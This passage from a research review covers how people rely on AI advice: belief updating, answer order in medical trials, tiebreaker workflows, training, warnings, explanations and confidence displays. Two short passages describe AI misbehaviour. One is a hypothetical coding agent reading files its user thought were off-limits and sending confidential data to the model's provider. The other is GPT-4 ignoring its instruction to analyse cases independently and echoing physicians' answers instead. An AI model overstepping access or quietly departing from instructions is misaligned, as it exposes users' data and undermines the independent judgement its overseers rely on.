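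Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over between tasks as irrational. That is too strict for ordinary use, because a model that does well on one task is more likely to do well on another. The carry-over misled people in this experiment because the researchers had chosen three accuracies that were far apart.

People were also slow to change their minds about the AI within a task. Before each task, they estimated what they would believe about the AI after one right answer and after one wrong answer. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how far each later result should move a person's belief under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Their beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. If people answered the initial questions carelessly, the true figure is probably somewhat higher than half.

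People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they felt confident in themselves. They differed in how accurate they thought the AI was even before they had seen it do anything. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an initial estimate of the AI's accuracy that was about 8 points higher.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people lose confidence in an AI faster when it fails at something easy than when it fails at something hard. In the experiment, 577 US adults first watched an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves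 and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

People bid 27 cents on average after seeing one failure, 24 after seeing three, and 21 after seeing five. They bid 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the easy failures lowered people's general opinion of how useful AI is slightly more than the hard ones did.

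The bids are consistent with the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found. Someone who expected the success rate they had just seen, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the record. That is a drop of 20 cents from the best record to the worst, but the actual bids dropped by only 6. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may explain part of this difference.

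Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an AI whose strengths differ from a person's if they can clearly see where it fails. Nobody is confused that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. In the researchers' experiment, the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so the pattern of failures was easy to see. The consultants who used GPT-4 to choose a brand had no such pattern to guide them. The average bids in the diagram experiment also measure only how much people wanted to use the tool, not whether they had learned which diagrams to give it.

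### Can people learn where a general-purpose AI fails?

Results from the game suggest that people learn an AI's error boundary when the boundary is simple and consistent, the cases have few features, and they see the correct answer after every case. A chatbot that does many tasks usually meets none of these conditions.

The number of possible error patterns grows quickly with the number of features. If objects have three features with two values each, there are 12 patterns that combine two feature values, such as "small and round". With ten features there are 180, and with a hundred there are 19,800. A request to a chatbot has no fixed list of features. A user who gets a wrong answer about a train timetable may never find out that it was wrong unless she checks it or misses the train. Even if she does find out, she cannot tell whether the model is weak on trains, timetables, recent information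 or the way she phrased the question.

Developers could look for patterns in an AI's errors and teach them to users, but attempts to do this with language models have not fully succeeded. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They grouped the questions in two datasets by their existing labels and found large groups that language models often answered wrongly, so the errors are not too scattered to form patterns worth teaching. But automatic methods for finding such patterns had mixed success, so earlier experiments may have failed because they taught people the wrong patterns.

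Stringham and colleagues also propose testing whether the teaching worked by asking users to apply the patterns to predict when the model is likely to be wrong. This is a useful addition to measuring the accuracy of their final answers, because a person in the hotel-review task could know that the AI was probably wrong and still do no better. Researchers who recorded only final answers would then conclude that she had learned nothing.

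Few studies measure users' beliefs in a comparable way. The workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) lists interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests, drawings and card sorting among the methods in use. A person may do well on some of these and badly on others. In the writing experiment, the people who watched the longer video scored higher on questions about how the assistant worked but let more of its mistakes through.

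People who use a model repeatedly for one narrow job probably have the best chance of learning when it makes mistakes. A translator who checks a model's work on contracts every day sees similar cases and finds out which answers were wrong, much like a player in the game. What she learns may not hold for poems or medical advice, but the carry-over of beliefs between tasks suggests that she will apply it there anyway.

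With AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, a false belief can do harm even when every answer is correct. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who thinks a coding agent cannot read the files named in a .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software should ignore. The agent may read them anyway and send confidential data to the company that runs the model. Nothing prompts the programmer to question her belief, because she never gets a recommendation to accept or reject.

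## Does it matter who goes first, the person or the AI?

Designers can choose whether users see an AI's answer before forming their own (AI-first) or after (AI-second). The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first answer they consider, which psychologists call anchoring. People in an AI-first workflow may anchor on the AI's answer and accept its mistakes, while those in an AI-second workflow may anchor on their own answer and ignore good advice.

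### Before or after a first reading

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI's output together. The other eight recorded a provisional reading first, then saw the AI's output and could revise their reading.

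Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who saw it afterwards. Most of the 33 findings were absent from any given X-ray, so there was little to disagree about. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start recorded the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Fogliato and colleagues used a lenient 10% threshold for statistical significance because they had so few participants, and the difference between 71% and 65% would not have met the usual 5% threshold.

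The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% cut-off, where the AI's confidence is almost the same on either side but only findings above it are flagged. The AI-first group recorded 20% of findings that scored just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for the AI-second group. The flag therefore had more influence on radiologists who saw it from the start. This difference was mainly in minor findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the two groups accepted the AI's flags about equally often, perhaps because radiologists looked harder at these whether or not the AI had flagged them.

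The AI-second group hardly used the advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers where they and the AI had disagreed.

Overall accuracy was 91% for the AI-first group, 90% for the AI-second group and 94% for the AI alone. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who recorded nothing would have scored 93%. Fogliato and colleagues also analyzed the findings on which experts usually agree, where the answer key is most reliable. When the AI was right about these, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time and the AI-second group 94%. When the AI was wrong, they were right 62% and 66% of the time. At those rates, showing the AI's answer first adds 2 points when the AI is right and loses 4 when it is wrong, so it improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Differences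 this small could be due to chance, but they fit the accuracy equation: seeing the AI's answer first makes people follow more of its advice, both right and wrong.

Recording a provisional reading did not noticeably slow the radiologists down, but those who had to do it liked the AI less. They called it useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, and rated it much lower for speeding up their work. After recording a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the AI-first group. People who have already committed to an answer may be less concerned when an AI disagrees with them.

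Anchoring on AI also occurs outside medicine. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary and user reviews before rating products. The summary had more influence on their opinions and intention to buy when they saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. Opinions about a product have no right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether this effect is harmful. Results on accuracy are less consistent, as Fogliato and colleagues cite one experiment with laypeople in which predicting first improved accuracy slightly and another that found no difference.

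### Physicians and a chatbot

The radiologists saw only scores and flags. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI goes first when the AI is a chatbot that also explains its reasoning and comments on the physician's. They recruited 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, between December 2024 and January 2025. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which workflow it came from.

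The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4 with custom instructions, which newer models have since overtaken. In the AI-first workflow, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before writing their answers. In the AI-second workflow, 43 physicians answered first, using any non-AI sources they liked, then pasted in the case and their answers. The AI replied with its own analysis and a table that compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each one. The physicians then decided whether to keep or revise their answers. Those in the AI-first group could also ask for the comparison.

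Physicians in the AI-first group scored 85% on average, those in the AI-second group 82%, and those using conventional resources 75%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The results make a large advantage for either order unlikely, but AI-first could still have a moderate one.

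The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher, or about a third of a point out of four, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient most directly. The groups' scores on the evidence for and against each diagnosis did not differ significantly. The advantage is a good reason to run another trial, but it is weak evidence by itself. It was one of several secondary results, and the analysis treated cases from the same physician as unrelated, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

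The AI-second workflow usually helped. After physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and nearly all the drops were a single point. These physicians were much more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because they had to reconsider each case after reading specific criticisms, while the radiologists could glance at a list of scores and move on.

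### What the 75% and the AI's own score mean

The 75% for conventional resources is the score of the AI-second group's first answers, not that of a third group. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore compares the same physicians on the same cases, which makes it fairly precise. But no group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the rise may come from taking a second look. Physicians who knew the AI's analysis was coming may also have put less effort into their first answers.

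The AI-first group answered only once, so revising can't explain its score. However, its 10-point advantage is over the first drafts of other physicians, who used conventional resources. Everett and colleagues also randomized whole sessions of up to five physicians instead of individuals, so chance differences between sessions could affect the results more.

The paper's summary puts the AI's score alone at 90%, which matches the median of 89.5% given later, but its results section gives an average of 87%. The 87% is the right comparison because the physicians' scores are also averages. By either figure, the physicians improved with the AI but did not outscore it, so the trial found augmentation but no synergy. The difference between the AI and the physicians who used it was not statistically significant, but the AI's score comes from only 30 graded answers. It may also be slightly too low,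 because the AI listed seven next steps in no particular order and the graders counted only the first three.

### When the AI anchors on the person

The custom instructions told GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do this. To check, Everett and colleagues compared 29 sets of first answers from the AI-second group with two kinds of AI analysis of the same cases, one written after the AI had received those answers and one written without them. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in 48% of the analyses written with the answers and 3% of those written without them. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

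A second opinion is less useful if it copies the first. A physician who finds her own diagnoses on the AI's list may take the match as independent confirmation, much as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment treated overlapping evidence as new. The AI listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of hers and still add two. The check covered only two of the six cases, and the researchers thought of it after the trial, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss.

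This also complicates the comparison between the two orders, because the AI's advice leaned towards the physicians' own first answers in the AI-second group but not in the AI-first group. If AI-first really is better for final diagnoses, the reason may be that the AI's advice was more independent, not that physicians were more open to it. Designers could prevent the problem by having the model write its analysis before it receives the physician's answers, and showing the analysis only after the physician has answered. This would keep the analysis independent without relying on the model to follow an instruction.

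### Did the workflow make the difference?

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), used the same six cases and the same scale but tested an ordinary chatbot. It randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4 through ChatGPT, which they could use however they liked. Access to the chatbot made no significant difference to physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

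| | Goh and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2023 | Winter 2024–25 |
| Conventional resources | 74% | 75% |
| With the AI | 76% | 82% AI-second, 85% AI-first |
| Gain in points (95% interval) | 2 (−4 to 8) | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) AI-second, 9.9 (4.7 to 15) AI-first |
| AI alone (median) | 92% | 89.5% |
| Physicians who used such AI at least weekly | 16% | 39% |

The scores in the Goh column are medians, and the physicians' scores in the Everett column are averages. Physicians without AI scored about the same in both trials, and so did the AI alone. Everett and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from adapting the chatbot for collaboration, since the model itself was no better. This is plausible because physicians in the later workflow pasted in the whole case, which avoided a known problem. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the AI often had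 to work from a partial description.

But the ordinary chatbot and the structured workflow were tested in separate trials, so physicians weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. The trials took place a year apart with different physicians and graders, and the physicians in the later trial had much more experience with AI. In the earlier trial, physicians who used language models more than once a month gained about 5 points from the chatbot, while the others gained nothing. Those subgroups were small, so the difference could be chance, but experience could explain some of the improvement in the later trial, as could the second look that the AI-second group had.

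The two trials may even agree, since a true gain of 6 points would fit all three intervals in the table. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, similarly argues that the result from Goh and colleagues rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The review adds that the trial tested none of the proposed reasons for the physicians' poor use of GPT-4, such as bad prompts or anchoring on their own first diagnosis.

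If the workflow did help, it is unclear which part was responsible. Everett and colleagues changed several things at once, including the pasted case, the format of the AI's reply, the comparison table and the criticism of each diagnosis. Testing these separately would show whether a hospital needs the whole system or only a button that sends the AI the full case.

Clinicians can benefit a lot from a newer model and still do much worse than the model alone. In a 2026 trial with GPT-5, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the correct diagnosis of a kidney problem among their top three 57.5% of the time with the AI's suggestions and 37.2% without them. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The paper suggests that presenting the suggestions in a fixed format may have encouraged clinicians to think about them. However, the control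 group had no other resources to consult, so it was easier to beat than the one in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

### Keeping the two judgements separate

Whether the person or the AI goes first, one judgement can influence the other. The hybrid confirmation tree, the tiebreaker workflow in *Beyond AI advice*, avoids this by having a person and the AI judge each case separately. Only if they disagree does a second person decide, also without seeing the AI's answer.

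Suppose there are two possible answers, each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways: the first person and the AI are both right, the first person is right and the second person sides with them, or the AI is right and the second person sides with it. The probabilities add up to

accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

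If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the three terms are 56%, 9.8% and 16.8%. The total is 82.6%, better than either the people or the AI alone. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two votes differ, which happens here in 38% of cases.

With an 80% accurate AI, this workflow beats the AI alone only if people are right more than two-thirds of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, its accuracy falls to 74.4%.

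Some cases are hard for everyone, so errors are not independent in practice. If they were, the second person, who breaks the tie, would be about equally accurate whether the AI or the first person was right. In the data, tiebreakers were right in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The formula therefore overstates the benefit when people and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong.

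Even so, the tiebreaker workflow was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. This was true in all ten datasets, which included skin cancer, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. The improvement ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points. The improvement came from cases where the AI was right and the person was wrong, because people who were given advice switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time.

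The tiebreakers were worse than advised people at stopping the AI's mistakes (47% against 80%). At the pooled rates, about 34 of every 100 cases are disagreements, and tiebreakers get about 21 of these right, compared with between 17 and 18 for advised people. The tiebreaker workflow is more accurate on average because the AI was right in most disagreements. If an AI's rare mistakes are the ones that do serious harm, giving people its advice may be safer even though it is less accurate overall.

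Explaining the AI's advice did not remove the difference. The tiebreaker workflow was clearly more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons with explained advice, about equal in two and worse in three. Those three were all in the hotel-review task, where a tiebreaker was hardly better than chance.

### The cost of a second person

The second person had to judge between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the 4.45-point improvement may therefore come from using more people, and an organisation would have to compare it with what the same hours could achieve elsewhere. For example, a hospital could instead have a second doctor check the most uncertain cases in an ordinary AI-advised workflow, and this result does not show which use of the doctor would be better.

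A tiebreaker is easier to justify when that person is accurate. In the five studies where the same people worked with and without AI, the researchers sorted participants into thirds by their accuracy without AI. The least accurate third did 17 points better with a tiebreaker from the most accurate third than with AI advice. With a tiebreaker from the least accurate third, people at every level did slightly worse than with AI advice. A clinic could therefore have junior staff read every case and call on a senior colleague only when they and the AI disagree.

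The researchers took judgements that people had made alone, paired them in every possible combination and calculated what the workflow would have decided. This is a sensible use of existing data, and it includes many more judgements than a new experiment could easily collect. But nobody in these datasets worked this way, so the calculation can't show how the workflow would change people's behaviour. A first reader may take less care if they know that a colleague will settle disagreements, and a tiebreaker may take more care if they know that a case is disputed.

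The 34% is also partly an estimate. In four of the ten datasets, people did not answer before seeing the advice, so the researchers inferred how many had switched by comparing people with and without advice. All ten tasks had two possible answers. With more than two, the tiebreaker could choose an answer that neither the first person nor the AI had picked, and the workflow would need another rule.

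### Advice that arrives too late

In an emergency, people may decide before the AI has enough information to advise them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff trained in trauma care. Participants listened to reports of 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They could answer at any time until 30 seconds after the report ended. In six cases, a screen summarised the information as it came in, and at the end a simulated AI recommended what to do. The recommendations were right 75% of the time.

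Participants often answered and moved on to the next case before seeing the AI's recommendation. This happened in 103 of the 306 decisions where the recommendation was correct and 31 of the 102 where it was wrong. Participants who had already chosen an answer when they saw the recommendation usually kept it. They switched in only 15 of the 66 cases where their answer was wrong and the recommendation was right, and in 2 of the 31 where their answer was right and the recommendation was wrong.

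The odds of a correct decision were still 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no AI. The recommendation can explain only part of this, because answers that participants finalized before it appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 56% for equally early answers without AI. When participants had only the summary, their early answers were no better than without AI, even though the two AI screens were identical until the recommendation appeared. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore be due to chance or to differences between the cases.

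Showing the recommendation earlier would give it more influence, but the AI would have less information and make more mistakes. Participants gave about half of their first answers before hearing the results of the physical examination, and an AI advising them before that point would lack those results too. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest summarising information as it arrives and adding a recommendation once there is enough to support one. They also cite an experiment by Swaroop and others in which laypeople under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's advice first. When a delay could harm the patient, that speed may matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

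### Advice on request and advice that nobody asked for

An AI can also wait until someone asks for help. This avoids interruptions, but a person who doesn't suspect a mistake has little reason to ask. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians could discuss each case with the AI after reading its analysis. In the AI-second group, 14 of 43 never did, but all 14 changed at least some of their answers after reading the analysis, so advice can be useful to people who don't choose to discuss it.

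An AI can also give unrequested advice while a person is still working out what the problem is. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information. The study found signs of over-reliance, a risk one would expect from anchoring. Physicians who see a suggested diagnosis early may stop asking the questions that would rule it out.

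Whether an AI waits to be asked or interrupts could also affect how clients see the professional who uses it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 online participants play students planning their courses with a human advisor. In half of the versions, the advisor at first overlooked an invalid course. Then the advisor asked an AI to check the plan, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged the mistake unasked, or the advisor found it without AI by checking a rule book. Every participant ended up with a valid plan.

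Participants trusted the advisor less after a mistake and were less willing to use the same advisor again. It made no significant difference whether the advisor had asked for the AI's help or the AI had stepped in. Participants did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake. The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. Because the AI was always right, the experiment also can't show how people would react to an AI that interrupts with a false alarm.

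The students' trust also doesn't show which arrangement catches more mistakes. The advisor followed a script that set when to ask for help, whereas a real advisor would have to notice that something might be wrong. If clients think less of an advisor whom an AI corrects in front of them, advisors may prefer to consult the AI before the meeting, so they can fix mistakes without the client seeing.

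## Which changes to interface or training reduce misplaced reliance?

Whether the person or the AI answers first mostly affects how much of the AI's advice people follow. Other remedies are meant to help people follow the correct advice and reject the rest. These include training people, warning them, explaining the advice, showing the AI's confidence, and making people stop and think. Researchers usually test these remedies by planting errors in the advice, because a good model makes too few mistakes in a short experiment to show how people handle them.

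### Training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

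Physicians given clean recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors did no harm on the three clean cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the three with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a faulty recommendation was probably larger.

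The course did not make physicians immune to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. We can't tell from the trial whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison. No group worked without AI either, so part of the difference may come from the error-free recommendations helping physicians rather than the faulty ones harming them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a comparison without AI. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no AI advice.

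Long professional experience gives some protection against misplaced reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

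Reading a short text takes much less time than a course, but it may lead people to reject more right answers without clearly reducing how many wrong ones they accept. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight maths puzzles with GPT-4o's answers, half of them wrong. About half the students had first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The others read only a general introduction. Students who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference.

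The experiment somewhat exaggerates the harm, because students who rejected ChatGPT's answer had to choose from a list that left it out. A student who rejected a right answer to work the problem out herself could no longer give it. Rejecting wrong advice also does little for students who can't solve the problem. Across both groups, students who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one only 22 out of 69 times.

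Practice may reduce misplaced reliance more than reading does. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the reply and revising the prompt. Two days after the workshop, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts lacked important information.

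Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, against 10.3. Control pupils scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one, while workshop pupils showed no such drop. The workshop therefore seems to have taught pupils what to do when they doubted a prompt, although it did not significantly improve their ability to tell good prompts from bad. Which classes attended depended on school timetables, so the groups may have differed to begin with, and nobody tested whether the habits lasted.

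Training can also target how people judge their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing (2023)* found that people who overrated their ability relied too little on an AI. A tutorial made their self-assessment much more accurate, but their reliance did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

### Warnings

Warnings take less time than training, and designers can put them beside the advice. But a trial that reports only an average score can't show whether its warnings also led people to reject good advice.

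Suppose half the recommendations in a trial are faulty, and warnings raise scores by 20 points on those cases but lower them by 4 points on the rest. The average gain is 8 points. In a hospital where only one recommendation in 20 is faulty, the same warnings would lower the average score by 2.8 points. Readers can check for such a reversal only if the trial reports results for correct and faulty recommendations separately. The source of the warnings also matters, because a researcher who planted the errors can put a red label on exactly the faulty recommendations, which isn't possible when the errors are not known in advance.

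*To Rely or Not to Rely?* measured both kinds of mistake. 400 online workers answered two logic questions from a US law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad. One group saw a fixed disclaimer telling them to verify the information.

On the logic questions, the disclaimer led people to follow 71% of right advice instead of 66%, and to reject 56% of wrong advice instead of 44%. No other remedy in the experiment improved both, and the disclaimer hardly slowed people down. But it produced no clear improvement on the jar questions, and it didn't significantly raise accuracy on either task. The result needs repeating because it appeared in only one of the two tasks, and each task had only two questions. The researchers also expect people to stop noticing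 a disclaimer that never changes.

In experiments reported by the German research centre TRR 318, Peters and Scharlau (2025) told some participants to question every piece of AI advice while they classified shapes or judged whether images were real. The instruction hardly changed how people used the advice, and performance tended to get worse. Participants noticed without prompting when the AI began to make more mistakes, and trusted it less. When the AI improved again, their trust did not fully recover.

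### Explanations

Explanations can increase misplaced reliance on an AI instead of helping people see when its reasoning is faulty. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, tested explanations on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as its users. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not add to that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomized study in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations did not fully undo the harm.

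*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making (2022)*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, replies that people weigh the cost of checking against the benefit. On this view, explanations fail when reading them is as much work as doing the task. A simple version of the idea is that checking pays when

(chance that the advice is wrong) × (chance that checking fixes it) × (value of fixing it) > cost of checking

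Suppose 20% of the AI's advice is wrong, a check fixes half the errors, and each correction is worth 30 cents. A check is then worth 3 cents on average, and someone who thinks the effort isn't worth 3 cents will accept the advice without checking it. If an explanation exposes every error at a glance, a check is worth 6 cents and takes less effort. But if the AI improves until only 5% of its advice is wrong, even a check that catches every error is worth only 1.5 cents.

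In one experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation. On average, people who saw the most obvious kind accepted none of the AI's wrong advice, while people who saw a written explanation or only the AI's answer accepted some. The sample was small, and the researchers say the result needs to be confirmed with more participants, but it suggests that people reject advice when they can see that it is wrong. Such explanations are difficult to find for harder problems, since few diagnoses can be checked at a glance.

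Breaking a hard answer into parts can make it easier to check. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked claims that combined several facts. To verify a claim about a trade agreement, for example, they had to establish that it was a treaty, that it extended the trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization had joined it. Some participants worked through the same steps as the AI, with documents for each. When the AI's advice was misleading, they did better than people who judged the whole claim at once, but they did not do better overall. They also relied on the AI less, which helps only when the AI is wrong.

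In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)*, paying people for correct answers made them less willing to rely on AI advice and more accurate. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, accuracy rose from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people reached without AI. The researchers had deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on these questions, so relying on it less for any reason would improve accuracy. The result therefore does not show that paid participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

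### Confidence displays

An AI can also show how likely each answer is to be right. This gives the user information specific to each case, provided the figure is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Suppose a question has two options and the user is right 67% of the time, while the AI's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 95% and is perfectly calibrated. If the user's errors are unrelated to the AI's, her best rule is to follow the AI whenever its confidence is above 67% and her own judgement otherwise. She would be right about 76% of the time, compared with 72.5% if she always followed the AI. A confidence display can therefore help the user and the AI do better together than either would alone, even if the user doesn't know why the AI is unsure.

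*Engaging with AI (2025)* compared several forms of decision support and found that showing people the AI's confidence significantly improved how well their reliance on the AI matched its correctness. Visual explanations also improved this match, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

With language models, the problem is finding a measure of confidence to show people. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* used the probability GPT-4o assigned to each word and highlighted the less likely words in pink or red. But a word can have a low probability just because a synonym would fit equally well, and a wrong answer can consist of likely words. On the logic questions, people rejected 62% of wrong advice with highlighting and 44% without it. They also followed less of the right advice, 52% instead of 66%, though this difference was not statistically significant. People rated the highlighted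 advice as less accurate and less helpful, and their confidence grew more after wrong decisions about whether to follow it than after right ones.

A model can express doubt in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks (2026)* cites an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made users less likely to accept incorrect answers, though the effect depended on the wording. If every answer includes such a phrase, users can't use it to decide which answers to check.

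### Making people think first

A good explanation doesn't help someone who doesn't read it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued that people rarely study each recommendation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent. They borrowed the cognitive forcing function from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think.

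In one experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing either. These obstacles significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, so the users most likely to accept advice without thinking may gain the least.

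With language models, a designer can go further and leave out the answer. One group in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* received GPT-4o's reasoning but had to work out its recommendation themselves. In the jar task, people who had to do the last calculation rejected 43% of bad advice instead of 15%, counting any movement towards the advice as following it. But they followed only 67% of good advice instead of 91%. They also took nearly twice as long over the advice, relative to their first answer. Many seem to have decided that the calculation was not worth doing.

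The kind of question people must answer before reviewing an AI's work also affects how much they over-rely on it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both was no better. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so choosing between these designs by user preference would have favored the less effective one.

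Asking people to reflect more can make their results worse. In a study by He and colleagues, this happened when people who were checking claims step by step were also asked to consider how useful each document was. The researchers think the extra question overloaded them.

### Help that adapts to the user's trust

Most of these remedies treat all users alike, although someone who already doubts the AI has little need for a warning. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) adapted the remedy to each person's current trust in the AI. Participants solved 30 problems, either science questions or, for a group of doctors, diagnoses from lists of symptoms. For each problem, they answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

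The doctors' trust in the AI influenced whether they accepted its diagnoses, even though its confidence figures were calibrated. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

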